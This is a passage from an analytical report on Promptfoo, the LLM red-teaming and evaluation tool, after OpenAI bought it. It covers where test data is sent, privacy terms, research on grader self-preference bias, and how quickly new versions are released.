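| A local model for all generation and grading, with remote generation off | telemetry, or a record that the bank turned it off | nothing | nothing more |

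A bank that buys models only from Anthropic might well have no OpenAI key. Under Promptfoo's documented defaults, it would then use hosted inference for both generation and grading. Customers who avoid OpenAI are therefore the most likely to send their agent's answers to an OpenAI company without deciding to.

Some multi-message attacks also need the earlier conversation, according to Promptfoo's *Security Policy*. Account keys that the bank stores in its local environment stay there. But keys and login details that users type into Promptfoo's forms for setting up a target reach its servers, and Promptfoo warns users not to enter real secrets in those forms.

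Promptfoo's documents don't make clear which models its servers use, but its privacy notice allows the company to pass personal information to AI platforms that help it provide the service. TinyFish reported that the default grader runs on GPT-5. If the hosted grader does too, the bank's data would also reach OpenAI's model service, through Promptfoo's account.

If the bank uses an OpenAI key, its own agreement with OpenAI covers much of the work. OpenAI's *Korea privacy policy* (2026) excludes content that OpenAI processes for customers of its business products, so the customer's contract matters more than the public policy. OpenAI announced in 2023 that it would not train models on data sent through its API unless the customer opted in. Instead of using a key, a user can let Promptfoo work through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, with a ChatGPT subscription. A personal subscription may have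 different terms on training, so a company should check them first.

Promptfoo writes that its servers "usually receive only telemetry" from users with their own key, but the exceptions are large. Remote-only plugins and strategies still use hosted inference, and two of the three strategies that Promptfoo lists as defaults are remote-only. A bank that set an OpenAI key and changed no other settings would therefore probably still send data to Promptfoo. The command `promptfoo redteam poison` sends complete documents to Promptfoo's servers whether or not the user has a key.

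To use another company's model, the bank adds a line such as this to its test file:

```yaml
redteam:
  provider: anthropic:messages:claude-sonnet-5
```

Promptfoo's documentation is inconsistent about what that line does. The configuration page says it sets the model for both generation and grading. *Configuring Inference* says it sets only the grader, and that Promptfoo's servers can still write the attacks. The bank can avoid the problem by also turning off remote generation. It also needs to choose a model for any assertion that compares meanings or checks for unsafe content, because those may use a separate provider.

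Promptfoo warns that Anthropic and some other companies may disable accounts that generate harmful tests, and recommends "the default OpenAI provider". This could be serious for a bank whose live agent uses the same Anthropic account. The advice also sends business to Promptfoo's owner, although it may predate the purchase, since Promptfoo recommends GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, as state of the art on the same page.

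A local model avoids the risk to the account, but Promptfoo expects the tests to be worse. It calls the quality of local generation "generally low for most models" but gives no measurements. A bank could check this on a harmless demonstration agent by generating tests for the same rule with its local model and with Promptfoo's servers, then counting the distinct faults each set finds.

### What the off switches leave on

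Users control most of these connections through environment variables, which are settings that a program reads from the computer when it starts.

| Setting | What it turns off | What it leaves on |
|---|---|---|
| `PROMPTFOO_DISABLE_REMOTE_GENERATION` | hosted generation, including for SimulatedUser | telemetry, account checks, sharing, Cloud sync and test requests from the set-up forms |
| `PROMPTFOO_DISABLE_REDTEAM_REMOTE_GENERATION` | hosted generation for red teaming | all of the above, plus SimulatedUser's hosted generation |
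| `PROMPTFOO_DISABLE_TELEMETRY` | usage analytics | hosted inference, account checks and one record of the opt-out |

Telemetry records which commands people run and which types of assertion, plugin and strategy they use. It excludes prompts, answers, test cases and account keys, and none of the fields Promptfoo lists would identify the model under test. According to Promptfoo's *Telemetry*, Promptfoo also collects an email address and a user ID if the user's local settings contain account details. This seems to conflict with the statement in Promptfoo's *Frequently asked questions* that the company collects no personally identifiable information through product analytics.

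Turning telemetry off sends Promptfoo one last message, which can include the user's email address, so that the company can count opt-outs. The disclosure is small, but it matters to a team that has promised its security department that nothing will leave the network.

Promptfoo has become more careful about what it claims the switches do. In a 2025 copy of its FAQ, it told users that five switches would "disable all outbound network requests". In the current version, it says that a nearly identical list turns off "common hosted features" and that the switches "are not a network firewall". For strict isolation, the company now advises users to block outgoing connections themselves or buy its on-premises edition. If a switch fails to stop data going to one of Promptfoo's own services, the company usually treats this as a product or privacy bug, not a security vulnerability.

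Blocking Promptfoo's servers is fairly simple because it publishes their addresses. The program contacts api.promptfoo.app for generation and grading, api.promptfoo.dev to record consent for harmful-content tests, and a.promptfoo.app for telemetry. A company's network staff could block all three and run the tests. The failures would show which tests depend on Promptfoo's servers, even where its documentation is inconsistent.

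Microsoft chose to keep hosted generation off in GenAIScript, a scripting tool that can run Promptfoo's red-team tests. GenAIScript users who want the hosted service have to run Promptfoo directly. But GenAIScript requires a grader from OpenAI or Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, so users who avoid Promptfoo's servers this way still depend on OpenAI's models.

### The monthly limit and the on-premises edition

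*The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (Agent Security Index, 2026) reports that the free edition still allowed 10,000 probes a month in November 2026. At one probe per message, a bank that sends 400 single-message attacks in each run can do 25 runs a month. If each attack takes ten messages, a run uses 4,000 probes, and the bank can complete two runs a month.

Promptfoo counts these probes even when the user pays for another company's model or runs one locally. The company has justified the limit by citing the cost of inference, but that reason hardly applies to users who supply all of their own. When a user reaches the limit, Promptfoo shows a warning or, in some cases, an error that blocks further hosted inference. The company doesn't specify whether a run that uses only local models would also stop.

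The on-premises edition does not depend on Promptfoo's servers. It runs inside the customer's network, can operate without an internet connection and includes self-hosted inference for all plugins. A bank that wants the full set of tests while keeping its data to itself must therefore buy from an OpenAI company. Promptfoo sets the price for each customer.

### Whose privacy terms apply

Promptfoo, Inc. still appears to run the servers. Its privacy notice, dated 13 March 2026, names the company and mentions OpenAI only as an example of a model provider. The documentation for free red teaming also refers users to Promptfoo's privacy policy. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, don't mention Promptfoo. The available documents therefore suggest that Promptfoo's terms apply, although OpenAI owns the company and can change them.

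The privacy notice may not cover the people who use the tool most. It applies to consumers who use Promptfoo for "personal, family or household purposes" and excludes people who represent businesses, as well as data that Promptfoo handles on a business customer's instructions. A bank with a paid plan should have a contract that covers what the notice excludes. A bank engineer using the free edition may have no such contract, yet the documentation refers the engineer to this notice.

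The notice also covers only personal information. A description of the bank's agent, or Claude's refusal to answer a hostile question, may contain none, so the notice would do little to protect such data, even for a hobbyist to whom it clearly applies.

Promptfoo doesn't mention model training in the notice. It reserves the right to use personal information to improve its services and for "internal research and development", and to disclose it to "affiliates or others in our corporate group", which now includes OpenAI. It can also use information "for any purpose" once it has removed anything that could identify a person.

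These terms clearly permit product development at Promptfoo. They also seem broad enough to let OpenAI train models on test data that identifies nobody, since "any purpose" has no exception for training. It is less clear whether OpenAI could train on personal information, because "internal" research might mean only Promptfoo's. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has trained on any of this data. The notice sets no time limit for keeping data from hosted tests. The only fixed period it gives is two weeks, for results that users choose to share.

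OpenAI could remove most of this doubt by publicly committing to apply its API rule to Promptfoo's servers and train on hosted test data only if the customer opts in.

### Tests of rival models

Hosted grading shows Promptfoo which hostile inputs succeed against Claude or Gemini. Results from thousands of users would give OpenAI a detailed picture of its competitors' weaknesses and of the products businesses build on their models. OpenAI could use that knowledge in safety research, which might benefit everyone, or in sales, and the privacy notice does not prohibit either use.

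Engineers at Anthropic or Google would risk the most by using hosted grading on an unreleased model, because they would be sending the model's answers to a company their competitor owns. They can avoid this by grading with their own models and leaving out the remote-only tests. A business testing a GPT agent reveals less new information, since OpenAI already processes the agent's conversations.

### What a fork could run

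A fork of the public code would start with the 42 plugins that can use the user's own model, or 38 if the e-commerce plugins do need Promptfoo's servers.

The fork's developers could restore the other parts without redesigning the program on the user's machine. A 2025 copy of Promptfoo's code includes a setting, `PROMPTFOO_REMOTE_GENERATION_URL`, that sends generation requests to a different address. Promptfoo also lists setting up one's own generation service as an option for users who can't reach its servers. The fork's developers would need a service that handles the same kinds of request, models that will write hostile inputs, and someone to pay for the computing.

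If a fork's maintainers published the code for their replacement service, outsiders could inspect a part of red teaming that is closed today. Until that service was ready, the fork's users could run the remote-only plugins only if OpenAI let them keep using Promptfoo's servers.

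## Whether the owner could tilt a comparison between models

A company that compares GPT with Claude on its own machine can keep its data away from Promptfoo's servers, but it still relies on Promptfoo's choices in the public program. OpenAI could use those choices to favour GPT without reporting any false results. Users can see nearly all of them and change most of them in a line or two. The default grader probably matters most, because language models often favour answers from their own developer's models.

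### Ways to favour a model without a false result

| Route | How it could favour GPT | What outsiders can see | What a user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default grader | an OpenAI model marks the answers | the rule for choosing it, but not why it passes an answer | name another grader |
| Default settings | rivals' answers stop early, or rivals think less | all of it | set the limits for every model |
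| Slow support for rivals | requests to a new model fail or run with old settings | the delay, but not the reason for it | connect the model with custom code |
| Choice of built-in tests | tests target rivals' weak points | the tests that exist, but not those OpenAI decided against | write extra tests |
| Documentation examples | people copy files that use OpenAI models | all of it | change the model names |

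Default settings can skew a comparison even when nobody intends it. According to Promptfoo's *Anthropic*, a guide to testing Claude models, the program's default limit for a Claude reply is 1,024 tokens (pieces of words), or 2,048 if the model thinks before it answers, and the thinking counts towards the limit. If Claude uses 1,800 tokens thinking about a tax question, it has 248 left for the answer, or roughly 190 words, and may stop mid-sentence. A fair grader would mark that answer down. Promptfoo has to set some limit because Anthropic's interface requires one, and users can raise it by setting `max_tokens`.

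Thinking text can also affect the score. If Claude returns a summary of its thinking, Promptfoo includes it in the graded output unless the user turns this off. Under the length check described earlier, a 450-character summary would cut the score of a 100-character answer from 1 to 0.5. The newest Claude models leave the summary out by default, so this mainly affects older ones.

Some uneven defaults come from the model developers. Anthropic's interface defaults to high thinking effort for most recent Claude models but medium for Opus 5.5. OpenAI's defaults to medium for GPT-6.1 Sol, according to Promptfoo's guide to OpenAI models. Comparing Claude Sonnet 5.5 with GPT-6.1 Sol at these defaults would probably help Claude on quality and GPT on speed and cost. Promptfoo advises users to set the effort themselves when they compare Claude models. Even then, "high" may mean different amounts of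 thinking at different companies.

Slow support for a rival's model could lower its score as well as keep it out of a comparison. Claude Opus 5 has thinking on by default, whereas Opus 4.8 used it only on request, so Promptfoo gave Opus 5 the larger limit of 2,048 tokens. Without that change, Opus 5 would still have run, but more of its answers would have stopped early. Errors such as those from the rejected randomness settings described earlier do less harm because the user notices them.

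Before the purchase, Promptfoo kept up with new models from all three big developers. Its *Release Notes* for November 2025 list support for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, a useful baseline for judging OpenAI's record since. Users who don't want to wait for support can connect a model themselves, for example over HTTP, according to Promptfoo's *LLM Providers*, but then they have to handle that model's special rules.

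OpenAI could also shape the built-in tests by choosing the red-team plugins, as discussed earlier, and by setting the standards that ordinary assertions apply. According to Promptfoo's *Model-graded metrics*, `factuality` and `model-graded-closedqa` use grading instructions that OpenAI published, and `moderation` sends outputs to OpenAI's moderation service. The moderation service could suit GPT slightly better if OpenAI trains its models to similar standards. A user can avoid all three assertions by writing a standard in plain words and naming a different grader.

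Promptfoo's documentation examples lean towards OpenAI, though not everywhere. Most examples on the grading pages use GPT models. *LLM as a Judge*, Promptfoo's guide to model grading, demonstrates voting with three OpenAI graders. It explains that readers need only one account key for this setup, and suggests replacing one of the graders for more diversity. The sample file on the providers page, however, lists a Claude model first. The README uses an OpenAI key to show new users how to set one, and that key also affects which model grades their tests.

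### How Promptfoo chooses a grader

If a user doesn't name a grader, Promptfoo picks one according to the credentials it finds on the machine. Promptfoo's *LLM Rubric* gives the default for each:

| Credentials | Default grader |
|---|---|
| OpenAI key | GPT-5 (GPT-6 Sol in *Model-graded metrics*) |
| Codex or ChatGPT login | OpenAI's Codex |
| Anthropic key | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| Google credentials | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
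| Mistral key | the latest Mistral Large |
| GitHub token | GPT-5 |
| Azure credentials | the customer's own GPT model on Azure |

The two pages list different defaults for OpenAI, probably because Promptfoo updated only one of them. An OpenAI model is the grader in four of the seven rows.

Promptfoo uses OpenAI's model as the default grader when the machine has both an OpenAI key and an Anthropic key, and uses Claude only if there is no OpenAI key. Promptfoo's *OpenAI Codex SDK* says the program uses a Codex login only if it finds no higher-priority key and the user has installed a compatible version of Codex. The documentation doesn't say which model is the default grader for a user who has both Anthropic and Google keys but no OpenAI key.

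This rule matters most in comparisons between GPT and Claude. A user normally needs a key for each model, so an OpenAI model marks the answers unless the user names another grader. People who reach GPT through another company's cloud may get a different default. A team comparing Claude with Gemini might also have an OpenAI key on the machine from another project. The default grader would then come from neither of the companies being compared, as a careful tester would want.

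Promptfoo favoured OpenAI's models before OpenAI bought it. *Model-graded evals*, an old Promptfoo documentation page whose examples use GPT-3.5 Turbo, lists GPT-4 as the default grader, and users without access to it had to choose another model. The current rule is slightly more even, since it gives customers of Anthropic, Google and Mistral their own defaults. OpenAI inherited the preference, so its silence about the default is weak evidence of its intentions. But unlike the independent company, OpenAI gains from leaving the rule alone.

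Outsiders would probably notice if OpenAI changed the rule. DagsHub's 2025 copy of a Promptfoo software test file, *defaults.test.ts*, shows that Promptfoo chose its default grader in a public source file and that a developer could replace that grader for a whole program with one function call. The same file made OpenAI's service the default for moderation unless the user had set up Microsoft's.

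Most users can override the grader in the test file or with the `--grader` option on the command line. In the file, a grader named on a single assertion takes priority over one named for a test case, which takes priority over one named for the whole suite. One setting is easy to get wrong:

```yaml
defaultTest:
  provider: openai:gpt-6-luna      # the model under test
  options:
    provider: google:gemini-3.8-flash   # the grader
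```

If the user leaves out the last two lines, GPT-6 Luna grades its own answers. In a red-team run, it does so even with those lines, because Promptfoo then checks the first setting before the second. The company recommends listing the models under test in the separate `providers` block, as the riddle file does, and using `defaultTest` only for the grader.

According to Promptfoo's *Agent Rubric*, the `agent-rubric` assertion, whose grader can open files and run tools, uses OpenAI's Codex by default, whatever system is being tested. A team comparing Codex with Anthropic's Claude Code would therefore have Codex judge both, unless it chose Anthropic's agent or the open-source OpenCode as the grader. Users have to install Codex separately, so they are unlikely to use it without knowing.

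### Whether graders favour their own relatives

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own answers too highly, and family preference is the same tendency towards its developer's other models. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) linked self-preference to familiarity. Models acting as graders gave higher marks than people did to text with low perplexity, meaning text the model could easily predict, whether or not the model had written it. A model's own answers are usually easy for it to predict.

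A serious weakness of these early measurements is that a good model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that much of the strong models' self-preference was justified. Harmful self-preference appeared mostly on questions the grader itself had got wrong, and longer reasoning before the verdict reduced it. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) handled open-ended tasks by comparing each grader's scores with reference judgments of the same answers.

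Other work that year found large differences between graders. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude graders raised the scores of models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral graders did not, and one small Llama model gave itself lower scores. Most of the effects were small but could still change the ranking because the models' scores were so close. *UDA* (2025) reported self-preference ranging from -38% to +90% across graders on one set of questions.

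The most sceptical result comes from Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They suspected that a grader facing a question it can't solve is often guessing, and sometimes guesses in its own favour. To test this, they took cases where the grader's own answer was the worse of two, replaced it with an equally bad answer from another model, and asked again. They counted as self-preference only the extra support the grader gave its own bad answer over the substitute.

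The correction removed most of the apparent bias. On a set of open-ended questions, Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own worse answers a 37.6% chance of winning on average, but only 4.9 points of that remained. For Llama 3.1 8B on a reading test, the figure fell from 33.5% to -7.6 points, meaning it was harsher on itself than on others. For Gemma 2 9B, 22.9 of the 43.5 points remained. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, with 16 models and nine datasets, guessing accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The team also found little evidence that step-by-step reasoning helps, contrary to the 2025 finding.

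Some bias survives careful controls. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgments from four families of open models, which compared pairs of answers in both orders. No grader judged its own text, only text from a larger or smaller model in its family or an equivalent model from another family. Each family got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own grader than from the other three, with an average of 6.7 points. Adding blind human judgments of quality to the analysis didn't shrink the effect. Accounting for how predictable the text was to each grader statistically removed about 61% of the effect, which fits the 2024 explanation but doesn't prove it.

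The models in those two studies are all at least a generation old. The best evidence on recent commercial models comes from Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*. They had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers with the models' names removed. To separate bias from quality, they compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven models gave that answer.

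| Grader | Average place of its answers, all graders | How many places higher it ranked them than the others did |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 0.32 |

All eight graders favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average, and the two OpenAI models did so most. From the published figures, the other graders gave GPT-5.6 Sol's answers an average rank of about 4.7, while Sol gave them about 1.7. Across all graders, Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost level, so the choice of grader could easily determine which ranks higher.

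Some rows deserve more weight than others. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers first nearly every time, so it had almost no room to show more bias. The smallest effects, such as Qwen 3.8 27B's, could come from guessing, because a grader that guesses will move the weakest answers up towards the middle. Guessing can't explain GPT-5.6 Sol's result, because the other graders already placed its answers near the middle.

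Ansari and colleagues also tried two remedies. Removing the written marking criteria left the bias at 1.26 places. Showing the graders which model had written each answer reduced it by only 0.09 places, so the bias doesn't depend on seeing a name. Making the criteria more objective doesn't seem to remove the bias either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested yes-or-no criteria, much like Promptfoo's written standards, and Ansari and colleagues cite it as finding that self-preference persisted.

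The medical study has two important limits. Doctors have not finished checking the answers, so GPT-5.6 Sol might sometimes be right where the others are wrong. The graders also ranked eight answers side by side, which resembles Promptfoo's `select-best` assertion more than its usual pass-or-fail check of one answer at a time.

Several studies found little bias or none. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 to grade explanations of how parts of a neural network work. Each gave its own model a slightly higher accuracy score than the other did (0.73 against 0.67 for GPT, and 0.90 against 0.85 for Gemini), but both ranked the four models tested in the same order. The GPT grader also scored the quality of GPT's descriptions lower than Gemini did. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement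 Learning* (2026), the Gemma and Llama graders favoured their own families by 3.8% and 2.6%, and the Qwen grader marked its family down by 2.8%.

Self-preference also depends on the subject of the test. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) reports that, in the study of yes-or-no criteria, Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured its own programming answers but was biased against its own medical ones. The paper's own tests across several subjects found almost no self-preference in that model.

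So a GPT grader might well favour GPT in a Promptfoo comparison, but nobody can infer the size of the effect from these studies, because it varies with the grader and the task, and none of the studies tested GPT-6 Sol.

### How a small bias can change the winner

Suppose a team gives the same 500 cases to model A, which comes from the grader's family, and model B, which doesn't. A actually passes 400 cases (80%) and B passes 410 (82%). The grader marks all of B's answers correctly but wrongly passes 15 of A's 100 failures. This raises A's total to 415 (83%), so A appears to be the better model.

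The bias matters only because it is uneven. If the grader also wrongly passed 15% of B's 90 failures, B would score 84.7% and stay ahead. Wrongly passing the same share of each model's failures can narrow the gap but never reverse it. If the grader is lenient only towards A, A overtakes B once the grader wrongly passes more than ten of A's 100 failures, because B's true lead is ten cases.

Real graders fall on both sides of that 10%. Roytburg and colleagues measured extra support of 4.9% from Qwen 2.5 7B and 22.9% from Gemma 2 9B. If those figures carried over directly to pass-or-fail grading, Qwen would raise A's score to about 81%, still behind B, and Gemma would raise it to 84.6%, ahead of B. The comparison is rough because their graders chose between two answers instead of passing or failing each one.

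The 3-point shift is not much larger than ordinary chance. If the two models had answered separate random sets of 500 cases, the standard error of the difference between their pass rates, a measure of how much it would vary from one sample to the next, would be:

√(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 500 + 0.82 × 0.18 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points

The shift is therefore about 1.2 standard errors, and B's true lead of 2 points is 0.8 standard errors. A careful team would not declare a winner from either the true or the biased scores.

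But Promptfoo gives every model the same cases, which makes the comparison more precise. If A alone passes 20 cases, B alone passes 30, and they agree on the other 450, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points. The 3-point shift is more than two standard errors.

Adding test cases reduces random error but does not correct a biased grader. With 50,000 cases in separate samples, the standard error would fall to about 0.25 points. A's false lead of 1 point would then be about four standard errors, so the team would be confident in the wrong answer.

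### How to check a comparison

The surest protection is to use fixed checks in code wherever the task allows, since a search for the word "towel" applies the same test to every model's answer. A team can also compare the results of its fixed and graded checks. If GPT leads only on the graded ones, its answers may really be more helpful, but someone should read a sample to find out.

For checks that need judgement, the team can have another company's model grade the same saved answers. Promptfoo's `echo` provider makes this easy because it returns stored text instead of calling a model. The team should then see whether each model scores higher when the grader comes from its own family.

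Awuni and colleagues found that comparing the marks a grader gives its own model family with those it gives other families mostly measures how good the models are. In their study, the Yi grader looked fair by this measure because it gave Yi's answers no more support than other families' answers. But it gave Yi 49.7% support, 7.6 points more than the 42.1% average from the other graders. The simpler measure also made Qwen, the strongest family, look about twice as biased as it was.

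Promptfoo lets users have three graders vote and require two passes. Voting helps less if all three graders come from one company, as in the guide's example. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a Qwen grader got 66.5% of factual questions right when the test included a misleading appeal to authority. Having a second Qwen model check its work raised that to 74%, but GPT-4o was a better checker than the second Qwen model on three of the four kinds of bias. None of the four was self-preference, but the result suggests that related models tend to miss the same errors.

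A sensible panel for comparing GPT with Claude would have one grader from OpenAI, one from Anthropic and one from a third company. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of individual verdicts differed from a balanced panel's when one grader was related to one of the two models.

The order of the answers can also affect assertions such as `select-best`, which choose between them. In the same study, graders picked a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the researchers swapped the two answers, and they mostly favoured whichever came first. Promptfoo's guide recommends randomising the order. Otherwise, a user who always lists GPT first might give it an advantage unrelated to the grader's model family.

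The best way to test a grader is to compare its judgements with those of people who don't know which model wrote each answer. Promptfoo suggests labelling 30 to 50 varied examples, adjusting the written standard until the grader agrees with people more than 90% of the time, and confirming the result on examples that were set aside.

That procedure would miss the bias in the 500-case example. The grader judges 985 of the 1,000 answers correctly, or 98.5%, which is far above the target. A set of 40 labelled answers, half from each model, would contain about four of A's failures, and the grader would wrongly pass fewer than one of them on average. The team needs to count wrong passes separately for each model, using a set with many more failures.

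Adding another grader can reduce the number of answers people need to read. In the example, a neutral grader that marked every answer correctly would disagree with the biased one on only 15 answers, all from A. People should also read some answers on which the graders agree, since both could make the same mistake. Human labels are imperfect too. The two annotators whose labels Awuni and colleagues used agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons.

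A team that repeats a comparison over time should keep the versions of Promptfoo, the grader and the models under test fixed. Promptfoo also advises running the reserved examples every week and reading ten samples if the average score moves by more than 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale. That threshold is too coarse for comparing models, because the 3-point shift that reversed the ranking would move A's average pass rate by only 0.03. Whenever a version changes, a team could instead mark the same saved answers with the old and new graders and check whether the gap between the models has changed.

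## What OpenAI has done with Promptfoo since the purchase

OpenAI has so far kept the main promises about the public program. In November 2026, eight months after the announcement, Promptfoo still had its MIT licence, its developers were still changing the code, and it supported recent Claude models. But new versions have come out much less often since the spring. OpenAI has told users of its own evaluation service to switch to Promptfoo. It also offers large companies a managed product called OpenAI Red Teaming. It doesn't seem to have announced that the tests it promised for Frontier are ready.

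### Licence and releases

Promptfoo's README still listed the MIT licence in April. Agent Security Index recorded the same licence from GitHub on 9 November, and there is no sign of a change since then.

Promptfoo was also active in November. When the data were collected, its latest version, 0.125.1, was 15 days old, and somebody had changed the code that day. Among the alternatives, garak's latest version dated from 16 October, PyRIT's from 4 September and Inspect's from 7 November.

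Promptfoo used to publish new versions far more often. Copies of its npm entry show a total of 333 versions in August 2025, 407 on 30 April 2026 and 411 by 1 June, according to Ecosyste.ms. After that, Enterprise DNA lists eight versions of the main program, from 0.122.1 to 0.125.1. There were presumably nine, counting version 0.122.0.

| Period | New versions | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 to April 2026 | 74 | about 4 days |
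| May 2026 | 4 | about a week |
| June to 25 October 2026 | at least 9 | up to 17 days |

The slowdown began some time after the sale. Version 0.121.4 was current on 11 April, and Promptfoo published five more versions by the end of that month. It may have published slightly more than nine versions from June to October, because Enterprise DNA's list may leave out some from early June, but at the old pace it would have published about 40.

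D'Angelo promised to keep "cutting releases" but set no schedule, so he has kept that promise. The team may be putting more changes into each version. It may also have less time for the public code now that it works on OpenAI's products as well.

The number of commits, or recorded changes to the code, is a rough measure of the pace of work. Promptfoo's repository had 8,187 in April, an average of about 230 a month since the project began. A fork's copy from August had 8,699, or 512 more. At the old average, those would have taken just over two months, but the two counts are about four months apart. This suggests that work slowed, unless the fork stopped copying Promptfoo's changes in June.

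A slower release schedule matters most when a company launches a new model. If Promptfoo versions come out every four days, users of a model launched on a random date wait two days on average for the next version. With a 17-day gap, they wait more than eight days on average. They can often run the new model in the meantime, but with settings meant for an older one.

The wait for Promptfoo to support a new model affects every company's models, but OpenAI knows its own launch dates. Promptfoo's staff could prepare support for a new GPT model in advance and publish it on launch day, but they would normally learn of a new Claude model when everyone else did. Anthropic could make up for this by writing the code itself and proposing it to Promptfoo, but Promptfoo would still have to review it and publish a new version.

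### Contributors and users

Cankurt's profile of Promptfoo gives 394 contributors on 6 November 2026. The Next Web had reported more than 248 in March, but other figures in its article dated from July 2025, so some of the increase probably came before the sale. Neither count separates Promptfoo's staff from outside contributors.

Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of promptfoo* lists 22 changes made by people and two made by bots in an older release, version 0.118.3 from September 2025. Two of the 22 came from first-time contributors, one of whom added support for OpenAI's open-weight models on Amazon's cloud. Promptfoo's staff wrote most of the rest.

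By November 2025, before the sale, Promptfoo had switched to a format that leaves out the authors' names. Outsiders can still count contributions in the repository, but nobody seems to have published a count for the months since March. D'Angelo's promise to keep reviewing outside contributions is therefore harder to check than the licence.

The number of npm accounts that can publish Promptfoo rose from four in August 2025 to five in April 2026. In June the project had 318 open issues on GitHub, counting proposed changes as well as bug reports, up from 68 in May 2024. Its stars, which GitHub users give to bookmark projects they like, grew about sevenfold over the same period, so the backlog grew more slowly than the project's popularity.

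Users don't appear to have left because of the sale. Promptfoo's GitHub stars rose 23%, from 21,987 in early June to 26,998 in November. Its npm downloads rose from roughly 80,000 a week in autumn 2025 (about 353,000 a month) to 228,000 a week by the end of April. People rarely withdraw a star, and automated systems account for many downloads, but these figures would probably still show a mass departure.

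### How quickly Promptfoo supports new models

If OpenAI were using Promptfoo against its competitors, slow support for their new models might be one of the first signs. Before the sale, Promptfoo was quick to support new models. It added Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, the day Anthropic released it, according to NewReleases' *github promptfoo/promptfoo promptfoo-v0.119.12* (2025). The same version supported the model through Google's and Amazon's clouds.

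For most other models from that period, Promptfoo gives only the month it added support, so the table shows the longest possible delay. The true delays may be much shorter.

| Model | Available to developers | Promptfoo support | Longest possible delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the sale** | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | August | 26 days |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | August | 24 days |
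| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | September | 1 day |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | November | 17 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | November | 12 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 24 November | same day |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | December | 20 days |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 December 2025 | December | 14 days |
| **After the sale** | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | by 30 April | 14 days |
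| GPT-5.5 | 24 April 2026 | by 30 April | 6 days |

Promptfoo's monthly notes may be slightly imprecise about dates. For example, they list GPT-5 under both August and September. The one-day limit for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is therefore less certain than the date for Claude Opus 4.5, which comes from a single dated version.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were both released after the sale. Cankurt reports that Promptfoo added support for Claude Opus 4.7 in version 0.121.6 and for GPT-5.5 in version 0.121.9, but doesn't date either addition. Version 0.121.9 was out by 30 April, so Promptfoo supported both models by then. The longest possible delay is greater for Claude only because Anthropic released its model eight days earlier. Promptfoo could have supported both models on launch day, or could have taken a week longer to support Claude.

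Same-day support was possible for both models. LiteLLM, an open-source program that connects applications to many companies' models, announced it for Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April and for GPT-5.5 on 24 April.

Later evidence gives no sign that Promptfoo supports OpenAI's models sooner than other companies' models. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, one day after Promptfoo published version 0.125.1. Promptfoo had published no newer version by 9 November. Unless its staff had added Terra in advance, no published version supported the model for at least two weeks after its release.

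Promptfoo has also kept up with Anthropic's models. Its guide to Claude covers models as recent as Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, so someone at or near OpenAI updated it after the sale. Cankurt's short list of updates includes no Gemini model, so it can't show whether Promptfoo has treated Google differently.

Outsiders could settle the question by recording the exact delay for each new model, but they would need patience. Suppose a new version comes out every 17 days and models launch at random times in between. The delays would then have a standard deviation of about 4.9 days. If Claude models waited five days longer than GPT models on average, it would take about eight models from each company for the difference to reach two standard errors:

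2 × 4.9 × √(2 ÷ 8) ≈ 4.9 days

At the rate both companies release models, that is probably about a year of data. If Promptfoo suddenly refused to support Claude, it would be obvious at once.

### The end of OpenAI Evals

OpenAI's Evals service ran tests on OpenAI's own platform. OpenAI's guide uses the example of a model that sorts IT support tickets into "Hardware", "Software" or "Other". The user uploads a file of tickets that a person has already labelled, and the service checks whether the model's answers match the labels. OpenAI's *Evaluate external models* adds that customers could test some models from other companies without an account key for them.

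On 3 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Evals, along with Agent Builder and a feature for storing reusable prompts on its platform. It planned to make existing evals read-only on 31 October and shut Evals down 30 days later.

OpenAI went ahead with the first step. In a copy of its deprecations page from 18 November, it listed Evals as read-only and told users to migrate to Promptfoo. On 24 November, its guide still gave 30 November as the closing date. Evals has very probably closed since then, although OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a separate notice saying so. OpenAI closed another product, the Assistants API, on schedule in August.

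The missing export button described earlier wasted at least one customer's time during the migration, because the first person to reply to cboisen repeated the guide's steps, including one that used a menu cboisen couldn't find.

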